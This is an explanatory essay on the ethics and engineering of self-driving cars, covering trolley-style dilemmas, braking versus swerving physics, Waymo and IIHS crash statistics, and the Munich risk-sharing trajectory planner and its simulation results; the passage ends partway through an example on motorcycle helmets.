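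Some writers at Streetsblog, a group of sites that campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport, accept that driverless cars will be safer but still object to them. Streetsblog New York City's *Thursday's Headlines* (2026) reports a panel at which the traffic engineer Sam Schwartz predicted more miles of driving and hence more congestion. By Waymo's figures, driving would have to increase nearly seventeenfold before serious injuries returned to their old level, so extra traffic does not defeat the safety argument. The site also argues that if people know a car will always stop for them, they will step out whenever they like, the cars will "never get anywhere", and politicians will face calls to restrict walking. A planner that gives great weight to pedestrians' safety could therefore lead to less freedom for them, a loss that no sum of injuries and deaths includes.

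Other writers discuss how self-driving cars behave in unusual conditions. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, grants that a robotaxi may be safer than a person on an average road in normal conditions, but asks what it will do when conditions become unruly. A Waymo car had already become stuck at an emergency in Austin. In Axios' *Future of Mobility*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says that people can "muddle through" novel situations, which machine learning handles worst.

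The stalled cars show a weakness in the usual definition of harm, which covers only injuries and deaths in collisions. By that definition, a car that stops when in doubt has an expected harm close to zero. But if it stops in front of an ambulance, somebody may die several streets away, and the planner doesn't count that death. Daniel Lurie, the mayor of San Francisco, has warned the state that emergency crews could face a wall of stalled cars, and Hatlestad quotes his demand: "Prove it before you deploy it."

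Hatlestad, who campaigns on transport for a climate group in San Diego, lists further failures. Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Three Waymo cars later entered an active closure on US 101, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from every freeway in the state as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Goodall had expected outsiders to be able to use the cars' records to ask why a car acted as it did. Waymo reports to the state where its cars stop in traffic and for how long, but it has redacted those details as confidential, so the public cannot check how often a stalled car delays an ambulance.

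## How often must a car choose between harms?

Von Hugo, Twohig and other engineers have told reporters that a well-designed car will almost never have to choose between victims. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), by the Harvard psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues, similarly argues that such dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not guide engineering or policy. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) still finds them of little use to engineers and lawyers, but suggests reworking them into tests of common sense on the road, which a car would take along with tests of the traffic rules.

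The case against planning for dilemmas has four premises: they are rare, a car could not recognise one, it could not control the outcome, and braking is the best response anyway. If all four were true, engineers could program the car to brake in emergencies without considering how to minimise suffering.

### Rarity

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) repeats Roy's doubt that a human driver has time to choose. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) goes further, saying there is no evidence that drivers ever face an instant choice between two fatal outcomes with no alternative.

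Choices between harms may be more common than the lack of evidence for them suggests. Police reports describe the crash but include little about the paths the driver did not take, so a crash that involved such a choice would look like any other in the statistics. Nobody appears to have published a count of real cases.

Driverless taxis provide a rough upper limit on how often a car must choose between harms. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Even if all three forced the car to choose between harms, that would be one such choice every 90 million miles. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would take nearly 7,000 years to cover that distance.

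The limit leaves out dilemmas that ended without serious injury, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so its count would omit a crash in which its car swerved clear and someone else was hit instead.

An event that is rare for one driver can be common across a whole country. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If a dilemma arose once every 90 million miles, a fully driverless United States would have about 35,000 a year, or roughly one a day if dilemmas were a hundred times rarer.

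Crash reconstructions support the view that most fatal crashes don't force a good driver to choose between harms, because careful driving would prevent the crash. In 2021 Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, the simulated car avoided every collision. When the software replaced the other driver, the car avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining cases, a human driver hit the simulated car from behind.

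Waymo ran these simulations of its own software, and a driver who caused a fatal crash is easy to outperform. In 2022 the company added a comparison with NIEON, a model of a sober human who is watching the road. In a smaller set of the fatal crashes, the model avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls the model simplistic because it considers only what a driver does once a conflict is visible, whereas a good driver would already have slowed down near a chaotic crowd.

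In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2019) argues that trolley cases are relevant even if they are rare. He notes that Lin, Goodall and others have offered plausible cases, such as a version of Marcus's bus on the bridge, but he is willing to grant that no car will ever face one. The ideal gas law, he says, assumes that gas particles have no volume. This is true of no real gas, yet the law describes a broad range of real gases well. Trolley cases can likewise isolate the features that make an action right or wrong.

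In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case he will hit and kill people in the crowd, or it can accelerate into him, which will kill him but deflect the skid. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, but a planner that minimises expected harm would have to ram the motorcyclist. Anyone who finds that monstrous has a reason to reject minimising suffering as a complete account of what a car should do, even if the situation never arises.

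### Recognition and control

An automated car has time to choose, unlike a human driver, but it may not be able to detect the facts that matter to the choice. Axios thought a car was unlikely to be able to detect people's personal details. A more serious limitation, which the philosopher Rebecca Davnall points out in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), is that a car sees a crowd from the side, so a third or fourth pedestrian may be hidden behind two others.

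A planner that minimises harm doesn't need a pedestrian's job or criminal record, but it does need a count of the people in each path. A wrong count can make it choose the more harmful path, which is a good reason to distrust a swerve that reduces harm only if the count is exact. The car must still choose a path, whether or not the count is right.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that trolley cases rest on assumptions in tension with one another. In Keeling's summary, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car going fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. Whether a car could ever face a dilemma and still have that control depends on how quickly it can stop and how quickly it can move sideways.

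### Braking and swerving

A car with good brakes on a dry road slows at about 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. If it steers instead, it must move about 2 metres sideways to clear a person or the corner of a vehicle. At a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², that takes √(2 × 2/6), or about 0.8 seconds.

| Distance covered | From 50 km/h | From 100 km/h |
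|---|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | 12 m | 48 m |
| Moving 2 m sideways | 11 m | 23 m |
| Moving 2 m sideways and straightening up | 16 m | 32 m |

In town, the range of distances at which a car could avoid an obstacle by swerving but not by braking spans less than a metre. At 100 km/h, it spans about 25 metres. The option to swerve therefore adds little in town and much more on fast roads.

The simple sum makes swerving look better than it is, because after 0.8 seconds the car is still moving sideways at nearly 18 km/h and may hit whatever is in the next lane. In the last row of the table, the car steers back halfway through so that it finishes pointing straight ahead. In town, the car could stop in less distance than this swerve takes. At 100 km/h, the swerve still needs 16 metres less than braking.

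Reaction time makes less difference to the comparison because it delays both manoeuvres equally. A delay of half a second adds 7 metres to each at 50 km/h and 14 metres at 100 km/h. Tyre grip matters more. Davnall explains that braking and steering share the same limited grip. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total and steering uses 6, about 5.3 remains for braking, since the two forces act at right angles. If the car needs more grip than the tyres can supply, it skids, and a sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one.

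A skidding car may also spin and hit something side-on, and cars protect their occupants least in side impacts. Davnall cites research on crashes in which a vehicle's speed changed by 30 mph. The driver's risk of death was 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side.

Braking also reduces the speed of any collision it fails to prevent. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. Full braking reduces the impact speed to 29 km/h. If the car instead swerves, brakes with its remaining grip and hits somebody in the next lane at the same distance, the impact speed is about 37 km/h. Research that Davnall quotes found that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. If the risk rises at a steady rate between those speeds, it roughly doubles between 29 and 37 km/h.

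In one of Lin's best-known examples, a car must swerve into either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman, and will kill both if it goes straight on. At the speeds above, though, braking in a straight line and hitting both carries about the same expected harm as swerving into one of them, even without counting the risk of a skid. Lin stipulated that either victim would die if hit, but a real car could not predict that with certainty.

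Davnall concludes that a car should always brake in a straight line, at least where its own motion is the main danger and no other vehicle is involved. The physics supports this for town driving. But her claim that swerving around an object within the stopping distance is always wildly risky is too strong for fast roads. A car doing 100 km/h that detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead cannot stop in time, and would hit it at 41 km/h if it braked. It could instead move 2 metres over and straighten up in the 1.4 seconds available, using under 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, about half of what its tyres can supply. The car can therefore swerve under control, and if somebody is in the next lane, its programming determines whether it hits the obstacle or that person.

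Two later writers accept braking as the default for other reasons. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve around a person or vehicle unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if we ought to divert the tram to save five people. He bases this on who is responsible for what. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, appeals to uncertainty, because a car that leaves its lane has to account for people it may not have detected, and a car that leaves the road also has to account for the ground conditions. He wants braking to remain the default at least until cars' software can estimate those risks properly.

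Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, describes a case in which braking doesn't help. An automated car has stopped in traffic near a pedestrian crossing, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph. The automated car can move into the next lane to avoid the crash, in which case the driver may hit a pedestrian, or it can stay and be hit. A planner that minimises expected harm stays, because whiplash is less harmful than death. Goodall points out that it would also stay if the impact would paralyse its passenger, which he thinks most people would find unacceptable. He also asks whether the rule should change if the car is empty. That case is easier for a harm minimiser, because staying endangers no passenger.

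This is probably the most realistic dilemma in the literature. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, more than any other type, though that figure includes crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. Waymo's totals don't show how often a pedestrian was standing in front of the Waymo car.

### Small choices, repeated

Most decisions that affect safety do not feel like moral choices. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Veljko Dubljević, who studies moral psychology at North Carolina State University, says accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as whether to drive five miles an hour over the limit. A self-driving car's planner makes such decisions constantly as it sets speed, following distance and lane position.

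*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares the software in self-driving cars to bull bars, the rigid metal bars that some owners fit to the front of their cars. A bull bar protects the car but does more damage to a pedestrian. Its owner never has to choose between her own life and somebody else's, but over thousands of crashes the bars shift injuries from people inside cars to people outside them. Software can shift injuries in the same way, and every car in a fleet runs the same software.

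A few centimetres can matter across a large fleet. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. Suppose its cars pass a cyclist every five miles, or 40 million times a year, and the software can either keep the car centred in its lane or move it 20 cm away from the cyclist. The risks below are invented, but the figure of eight cyclists a year is close to Waymo's actual rate of injury crashes with cyclists.

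| Position in lane | Risk to cyclist per pass | Risk to people in the next lane per pass | Cyclists injured per year | Others injured per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 20 million | 8 | 2 |
| 20 cm further away | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 4 | 4 |

If the injuries are equally severe, a car programmed to minimise suffering moves over, because eight people a year are then hurt instead of ten. Four fewer cyclists are injured, but two more people in other vehicles are. The difference shows up only over tens of millions of passes, so no passenger would notice it and no test track could measure it. But whoever sets the car's position decides which group has more injuries, as with Google's 2014 patent. The claim that dilemmas do not matter is therefore much stronger for sudden emergencies in town than for driving in general.

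### Waymo's injury record

A fleet's injury figures reflect the combined effect of these choices. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The human figures in the first two rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
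| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo takes its crash figures for human drivers from police records and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to the figures for serious injuries.

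The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost exactly the company's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

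Smart Cities Dive reports that the study covers 2021 to 2024 and that the two crash rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software prevents the first kind of crash more easily than the second, so a growing share of the remaining crashes may resemble Goodall's case at the crossing.

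The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the study. First, Waymo did not use freeways during the period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Swerving is also most useful on freeways, so the study provides little evidence about the roads where a car is most likely to face a real choice between harms. Second, driverless taxis often travel empty, which reduces harm because there are fewer people to injure, not because of the planner's decisions. Waymo's figure for pedestrians is a better test of the driving because it does not depend on how many people are in the car.

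There are still too few deaths to compare Waymo's fatality rate with that of human drivers. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the total distance Waymo has driven. Koopman says no company in the industry has enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about fatalities, and adds that a software update can make past results a poor guide.

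### Who bears the remaining harm

Koopman's main objection would hold even with perfect data. He imagines a country where every car becomes automated tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on marked crossings near schools, killed by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He doubts that the public would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks people would be right not to. He calls such a pattern of deaths a risk hot spot.

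The example is less of a problem for harm minimisation than it looks, because a planner trying to reduce total harm would also want engineers to correct an obvious fault like speeding through red lights. The two views conflict only when protecting one group increases harm to others.

Another of Koopman's examples comes closer to that. In it, wealthy people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so roughly 22,500 would die, yet total deaths would still fall by more than 40%. The total alone would make this look like a great success. Hölzer makes the same point about crash counts, which can fall while the danger moves from passengers to vulnerable road users.

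Koopman argues that any single score, even one that gives pedestrians more weight, lets safety gains for one group offset losses for another. He prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, in which a design must meet several separate thresholds. An automated car should be no more dangerous on average than a human driver, should not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and should obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason to break them. Once the car meets every condition, engineers may reduce total harm as far as they like. Koopman accepts that this may mean saving "not-quite-as-many lives" at first.

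How much Koopman's rule would limit a car depends on where the threshold is set. If the threshold is the risk that human drivers impose, a car that is far safer than they are can add some risk without breaking the rule. In the cycle lane example, moving over doubles the injuries to people in the next lane, from two a year to four, but the rule still allows it if human drivers would have injured ten. Waymo's cars seem to have this margin, since its figures show that injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%.

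Those categories are broad. "Pedestrians" includes children, wheelchair users and road workers, and seven injury crashes are too few to show whether any of these groups fares worse. Identifying such a group would take detailed records from every operator. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), mileage figures were available only for Waymo, and the institute warned that current data collection "isn’t good enough" for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

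## How is harm minimisation written as mathematics?

A planner needs an estimate of the risk to each person around the car, whether engineers adopt Koopman's thresholds or minimise the total. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses such estimates to choose a path, and is designed to reduce total risk and share it fairly. The three researchers, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), have published its code. When Nature Machine Intelligence published the work in February 2023, the university called it the first ethical algorithm to spread risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice (TUM, 2023).

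### From candidate paths to risks

Like other planners, the Munich planner generates candidate trajectories, scores them with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. Before scoring, it also estimates the risk each trajectory poses to each road user and sorts the trajectories by whether the car may use them. It then compares only those in the best available group.

The planner generates candidate trajectories by combining several sideways shifts from a reference line along the road with several target speeds. Five shifts and five speeds, for example, give 25 smooth trajectories. Each covers the next two seconds, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), reports that looking further ahead took more computing time without improving the driving much.

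The probability of a collision depends on where everyone else will be. A neural network uses up to two seconds of a cyclist's recent movement, the traffic around her and the road layout to forecast her position at intervals of a tenth of a second. Each forecast is a two-dimensional bell curve, highest at her most likely position. If 3% of the volume under the curve lies where the car's body would be at that moment, the planner records a collision probability of 0.03. This figure accounts only for uncertainty about other people's movements, not for errors in the car's sensors and steering.

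The planner multiplies the probability of a crash by the estimated harm to get the cyclist's risk at each moment, then keeps the highest value over the two seconds. If the risks at three successive moments are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.002, her overall risk is 0.003. Adding the three values would mostly count the same possible crash three times.

The Munich planner gives each vehicle a single risk figure, however many people are in it, because a car cannot detect how many occupants another vehicle has. Marcus's school bus with forty children would therefore count once in the total, like a van with only a driver. The planner departs from the minimum-suffering objective, which counts every person, whenever a full vehicle is involved.

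### Estimating the injury

The harm estimate combines physics with crash statistics. The physical part is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v, and their directions of travel differ by an angle α, then

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is the speed of one car relative to the other, and the fraction in front is A's share of the change in velocity. Suppose a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg car collide head-on, each at 50 km/h. Their relative speed is 100 km/h. The lighter car's velocity changes by two thirds of that, or 67 km/h, and the heavier car's by 33 km/h. The wreckage moves at about 17 km/h in the heavier car's direction, so the people in the lighter car have gone from 50 km/h forwards to 17 km/h backwards.

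The difference in velocity change is far larger when a car hits a person. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 30 km/h hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by little more than 1 km/h.

The statistical part converts delta-v into a probability of injury. Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). A person's MAIS, or maximum score, is the grade of their worst injury, and MAIS3+ means that this injury is at least a 3, or "serious". The Munich researchers define harm as the probability of an injury at that level or above:

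h = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀, c₁ and c_area were fitted to American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The formula is a logistic curve, which stays close to 0 at low delta-v, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off towards 1. With the invented values c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h and c_area = 0, the head-on crash gives a harm of 0.84 in the lighter car and 0.16 in the heavier one. The lighter car has twice the delta-v but about five times the harm. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve, which gives more harm at the same delta-v because they have no vehicle body around them.

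Crash records can introduce errors into a formula of this kind. In the American data, an impact on the driver's side looked worse than the same impact on the other side, but only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The researchers therefore treated the two sides alike. They also left out age and sex, which designers are supposed to ignore under official guidelines.

MAIS3+ is a threshold, so it does not separate a survivable serious injury from death. A crash certain to break someone's thigh bone and a crash certain to kill both score 1. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this to avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but treating the two as equal is also a decision. FMCSA counts a serious injury as about a tenth of a death, whereas a planner using MAIS3+ would choose a 90% chance of killing someone over a certain broken thigh. The problem is smaller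 in practice, because the planner estimates harm only from speeds, masses and angles, and a higher delta-v makes both outcomes more likely.

### Maximum acceptable risk

Before comparing trajectories by cost, the planner sorts them into four levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car could not physically drive. The second contains those that lead to a collision, the third contains those that exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains the valid ones. The planner chooses only from the highest level that has any trajectories in it.

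The limit matters most in ordinary driving. If a car is behind a cyclist on a narrow road and overtaking would expose her to more than the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind her, however late its passenger is. In a plain weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough time saving can outweigh any risk. The limit also covers the car's own combined risk from several possible collisions. If passing between a lorry and a cyclist gives the car separate risks of 0.01 and 0.02, its combined risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03.

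For valid trajectories, the cost is the sum of terms for risk, progress towards the destination and comfort. The progress term keeps the car from staying parked, which a car programmed only to minimise suffering would do. If there are no valid trajectories, the planner minimises the risk term alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify the maximum risk, but they suggest starting from the risk that human drivers now impose. They note that speed limits already involve a similar trade-off between safety and mobility. The maximum protects people only if at least one trajectory stays within it. In an unavoidable collision every trajectory may exceed it, and the planner then considers all of them, including ones that put a very high risk on one person.

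Sorting trajectories into levels is a mild form of an older method, lexicographic optimisation, which ranks the objectives themselves. *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles with Lexicographic Optimization Based Model Predictive Controller* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses this method. A lower-ranked objective matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same. If total harm ranks first and fairness second, a tiny reduction in total harm justifies any amount of unfairness. A weighted sum avoids this by letting a large gain on one objective outweigh a small loss on another, but somebody has to choose the weights.

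### The four terms of the risk cost

The risk part of the Munich cost function has four terms of its own. Take n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ and harms h₁ to hₙ. The planner calculates

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B/n) J_R

where the w's are weights. The terms stand for total risk, equality, the worst-off and responsibility. To see how they differ, suppose three people each have a 0.1 probability of being in a collision. On path A, the collision would do a harm of 0.9 to one of them and none to the other two, so the risks are 0.09, 0 and 0. On path B, it would do a harm of 0.4 to each, so each has a risk of 0.04. Nobody is at fault.

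| Term | How the planner calculates it | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | Sum of the risks, divided by n | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Equality, J_E | Average difference in risk between two people | 0.06 | 0 |
| Worst-off, J_M | Largest harm, raised to a power γ (here 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Responsibility, J_R | Sum of each risk times that person's share of blame, r | 0 | 0 |

The total risk term is the minimum-suffering objective divided by the number of road users, so that crowded scenes do not get larger scores. It favours path A, while the equality and worst-off terms favour path B. With equal weights, the planner chooses path B by a wide margin. It would choose path A only if the weight on total risk exceeded six times the equality weight plus fifty times the worst-off weight.

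The worst-off term is so powerful here because it contains no probabilities, so it penalises the most severe possible injury, however unlikely. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society arranges its institutions to benefit its worst-off members. The exponent γ is meant to bring the term down to the size of the others, but it mainly shrinks small harms. With γ = 10, a harm of 0.4 falls to about 0.0001, while a harm of 0.9 falls only to about 0.35.

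The planner accounts for responsibility by giving each person a value r between 0 and 1 and subtracting more from that person's risk when r is higher. People get a higher r if they break traffic rules. To test for this, the planner maps the area each road user could legally reach and checks whether the collision would happen outside it. People also get a higher r if they had more opportunity to avoid the crash, like a driver who runs into the car in front. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small r however well they drive, because the weight and speed of their vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

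Suppose the person who faces the harm of 0.9 on path A has run a red light and has an r of 0.5. After the subtraction, the total-risk score falls from 0.03 to 0.015 for path A and from 0.04 to 0.033 for path B. That strengthens the case for path A, but the equality and worst-off terms don't include blame, so with equal weights the planner still chooses path B. Jenkins asked how much more harm a lawbreaker should bear. Here the answer depends on the value of r, which the researchers leave others to set. They accept that software will sometimes misjudge blame, as a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing for his life.

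The preprint misprints this formula. Its last term subtracts w_B J_B, which cancels the first term and removes total risk from the planner. The text makes clear that the last term should contain J_R, and Geisslinger prints it that way in the dissertation. He also divides the term by n. Without the division, a person's risk would have a weight of w_B(1/n − r). With three road users, that weight is negative for anyone whose r is above one third, so the total-risk and responsibility terms would together reward the car for endangering that person.

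The researchers combine several principles because each one, used alone, can give an answer that few people would accept. Geisslinger's dissertation has an example for each, with two people and two options:

- Total risk prefers a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to one person over a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 to both.
- Equality prefers the certainty of the greatest possible harm to both people over a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them, because the first option treats them alike.
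- The worst-off principle prefers certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to each.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised this approach in the journal that had published the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the comment argues that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other. Both points seem right. Rawls was comparing the life prospects that different institutions offer, not the injuries that two-second trajectories might cause. Paths A and B show the conflict between principles.

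Geisslinger's dissertation treats such conflicts as a reason to use several principles, so that each limits the others. This is a fair defence of having more than one term, but it makes the choice of weights an ethical decision. Anyone who asks why the car took path B will have to be told that equality and the worst-off counted as much as the total, and will want to know who chose those weights.

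### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The researchers tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations in Europe, the United States and China. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others are hand-made to be dangerous. The researchers set all the weights in the ethical planner equal and compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that had no risk term.

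Most risks in the simulations were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish planner did.

Geisslinger repeated the test for his dissertation with weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. He took these from an online survey of 247 people, most of them young men in Germany. He also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes, on the scale where 1 is the greatest harm to one road user. The figures for other vehicles are his totals for everyone outside the car minus those for pedestrians and cyclists.

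| Planner | The automated car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Mixed (survey weights) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Including risk at all brought the largest improvement. Even the selfish planner reduced harm to people outside the car by 60%, because avoiding a crash to protect the car's occupants also protects everyone else who would have been in it. The selfish planner did worst where the occupants' interests differ from other people's. Hitting a pedestrian barely changes the car's velocity, so a planner that counts only harm to occupants does little to avoid it. The mixed planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists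 by more than half compared with the selfish one, but slightly increased harm to the automated car and to other vehicles. The other vehicles took about twice as much of this extra harm as the automated car.

Minimising total risk alone reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists from 3.41 to 1.58, and adding the fairness terms reduced it only slightly further, to 1.50. This supports the minimum-suffering objective, at least in these scenarios. Crashes hurt pedestrians and cyclists most, so minimising total harm already strongly favours keeping away from them. The equality principle alone protected them best but raised total harm by more than a third. The worst-off principle alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk, probably because it reacts to severe crashes even when they are extremely unlikely.

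The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The mixed planner beat the selfish one by 0.33 in total and lost to the total-risk planner by 0.31, and a single extra crash of moderate severity would account for either gap. Geisslinger and colleagues note that they had few accidents to analyse.

The simulated traffic was also unrealistic, because the other road users followed fixed tracks and did not react to the car. A driver behind it who would normally have braked might slowly run into it. The researchers left out the responsibility term because it was meaningless when only the automated car could avoid a crash. The hand-made scenarios were so hard that the winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36% of them in one round and 50% in the other. The harm totals are therefore useful for comparing planners but do not predict injuries on real roads.

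The results also depend on details of the planner. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) modified the Munich design by adding a term for total harm and improving the neural network that forecasts movements. In 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that they gave the new term too much weight, but its effect can't be separated from that of the improved forecasts. Still, the results fit the pattern that worried Koopman and Hölzer, in which total harm falls while the least protected people fare worse.

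### Risk from the other driver's position

When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, that driver does not know where the car is going, even though the car's path may be fully planned. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners should take this difference in information into account. Their planner estimates two risks for each pair of road users. The first is the risk that the other vehicle poses to the car, based on the car's information. The second is the risk that the car poses to the other vehicle, based on what that driver can probably predict about the car. An egoistic planner minimises the first risk, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two.

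They ran these planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging lanes, and 65 from recordings of the US 101 freeway. For the altruistic and collective planners, they repeated every scenario with three levels of uncertainty about what other drivers could predict.

The collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% compared with the egoistic planner, and lowered the risk cost for each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, whereas the collective car waited for it to pass. But when other drivers could predict its movements well, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap that it would otherwise have avoided.

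The altruistic planner, which ignored the risk to its own occupants, did worst overall. It put its own car at much greater risk without consistently protecting other people better than the collective planner did, so it came no closer to minimising total risk than the planner that ignored the risk to everybody else.

These percentages describe the planner's internal scores, not numbers of injuries. The researchers also chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. More importantly, the simulated drivers did not react, whereas a real driver who is surprised is dangerous because he may brake or swerve. The study shows that the planner can make a car less surprising with a modest loss in the car's own performance, but not how many crashes that would prevent.

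Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences between road users' risks, which is only partly fair. The delta-v formula already assigns more harm to a light car than to a heavy one in the same crash, and far more to a pedestrian than to either. But the planner does ignore what other drivers can predict about the car.

### Objections to adding up harm

Goodall's example of a motorcyclist's helmet shows how minimising total harm can penalise people for being careful. Suppose a car has to pass between two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A collision would do a harm of 0.5 to him and 0.8 to the other. If the car moves over towards the rider with the helmet, it becomes more likely to hit him and less likely to hit the other. With invented probabilities, the expected harm per 100,000 passes is:

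| Car's position | Rider with helmet | Rider without helmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between them | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Closer to the rider with the helmet | 70 | 56 | 126 |

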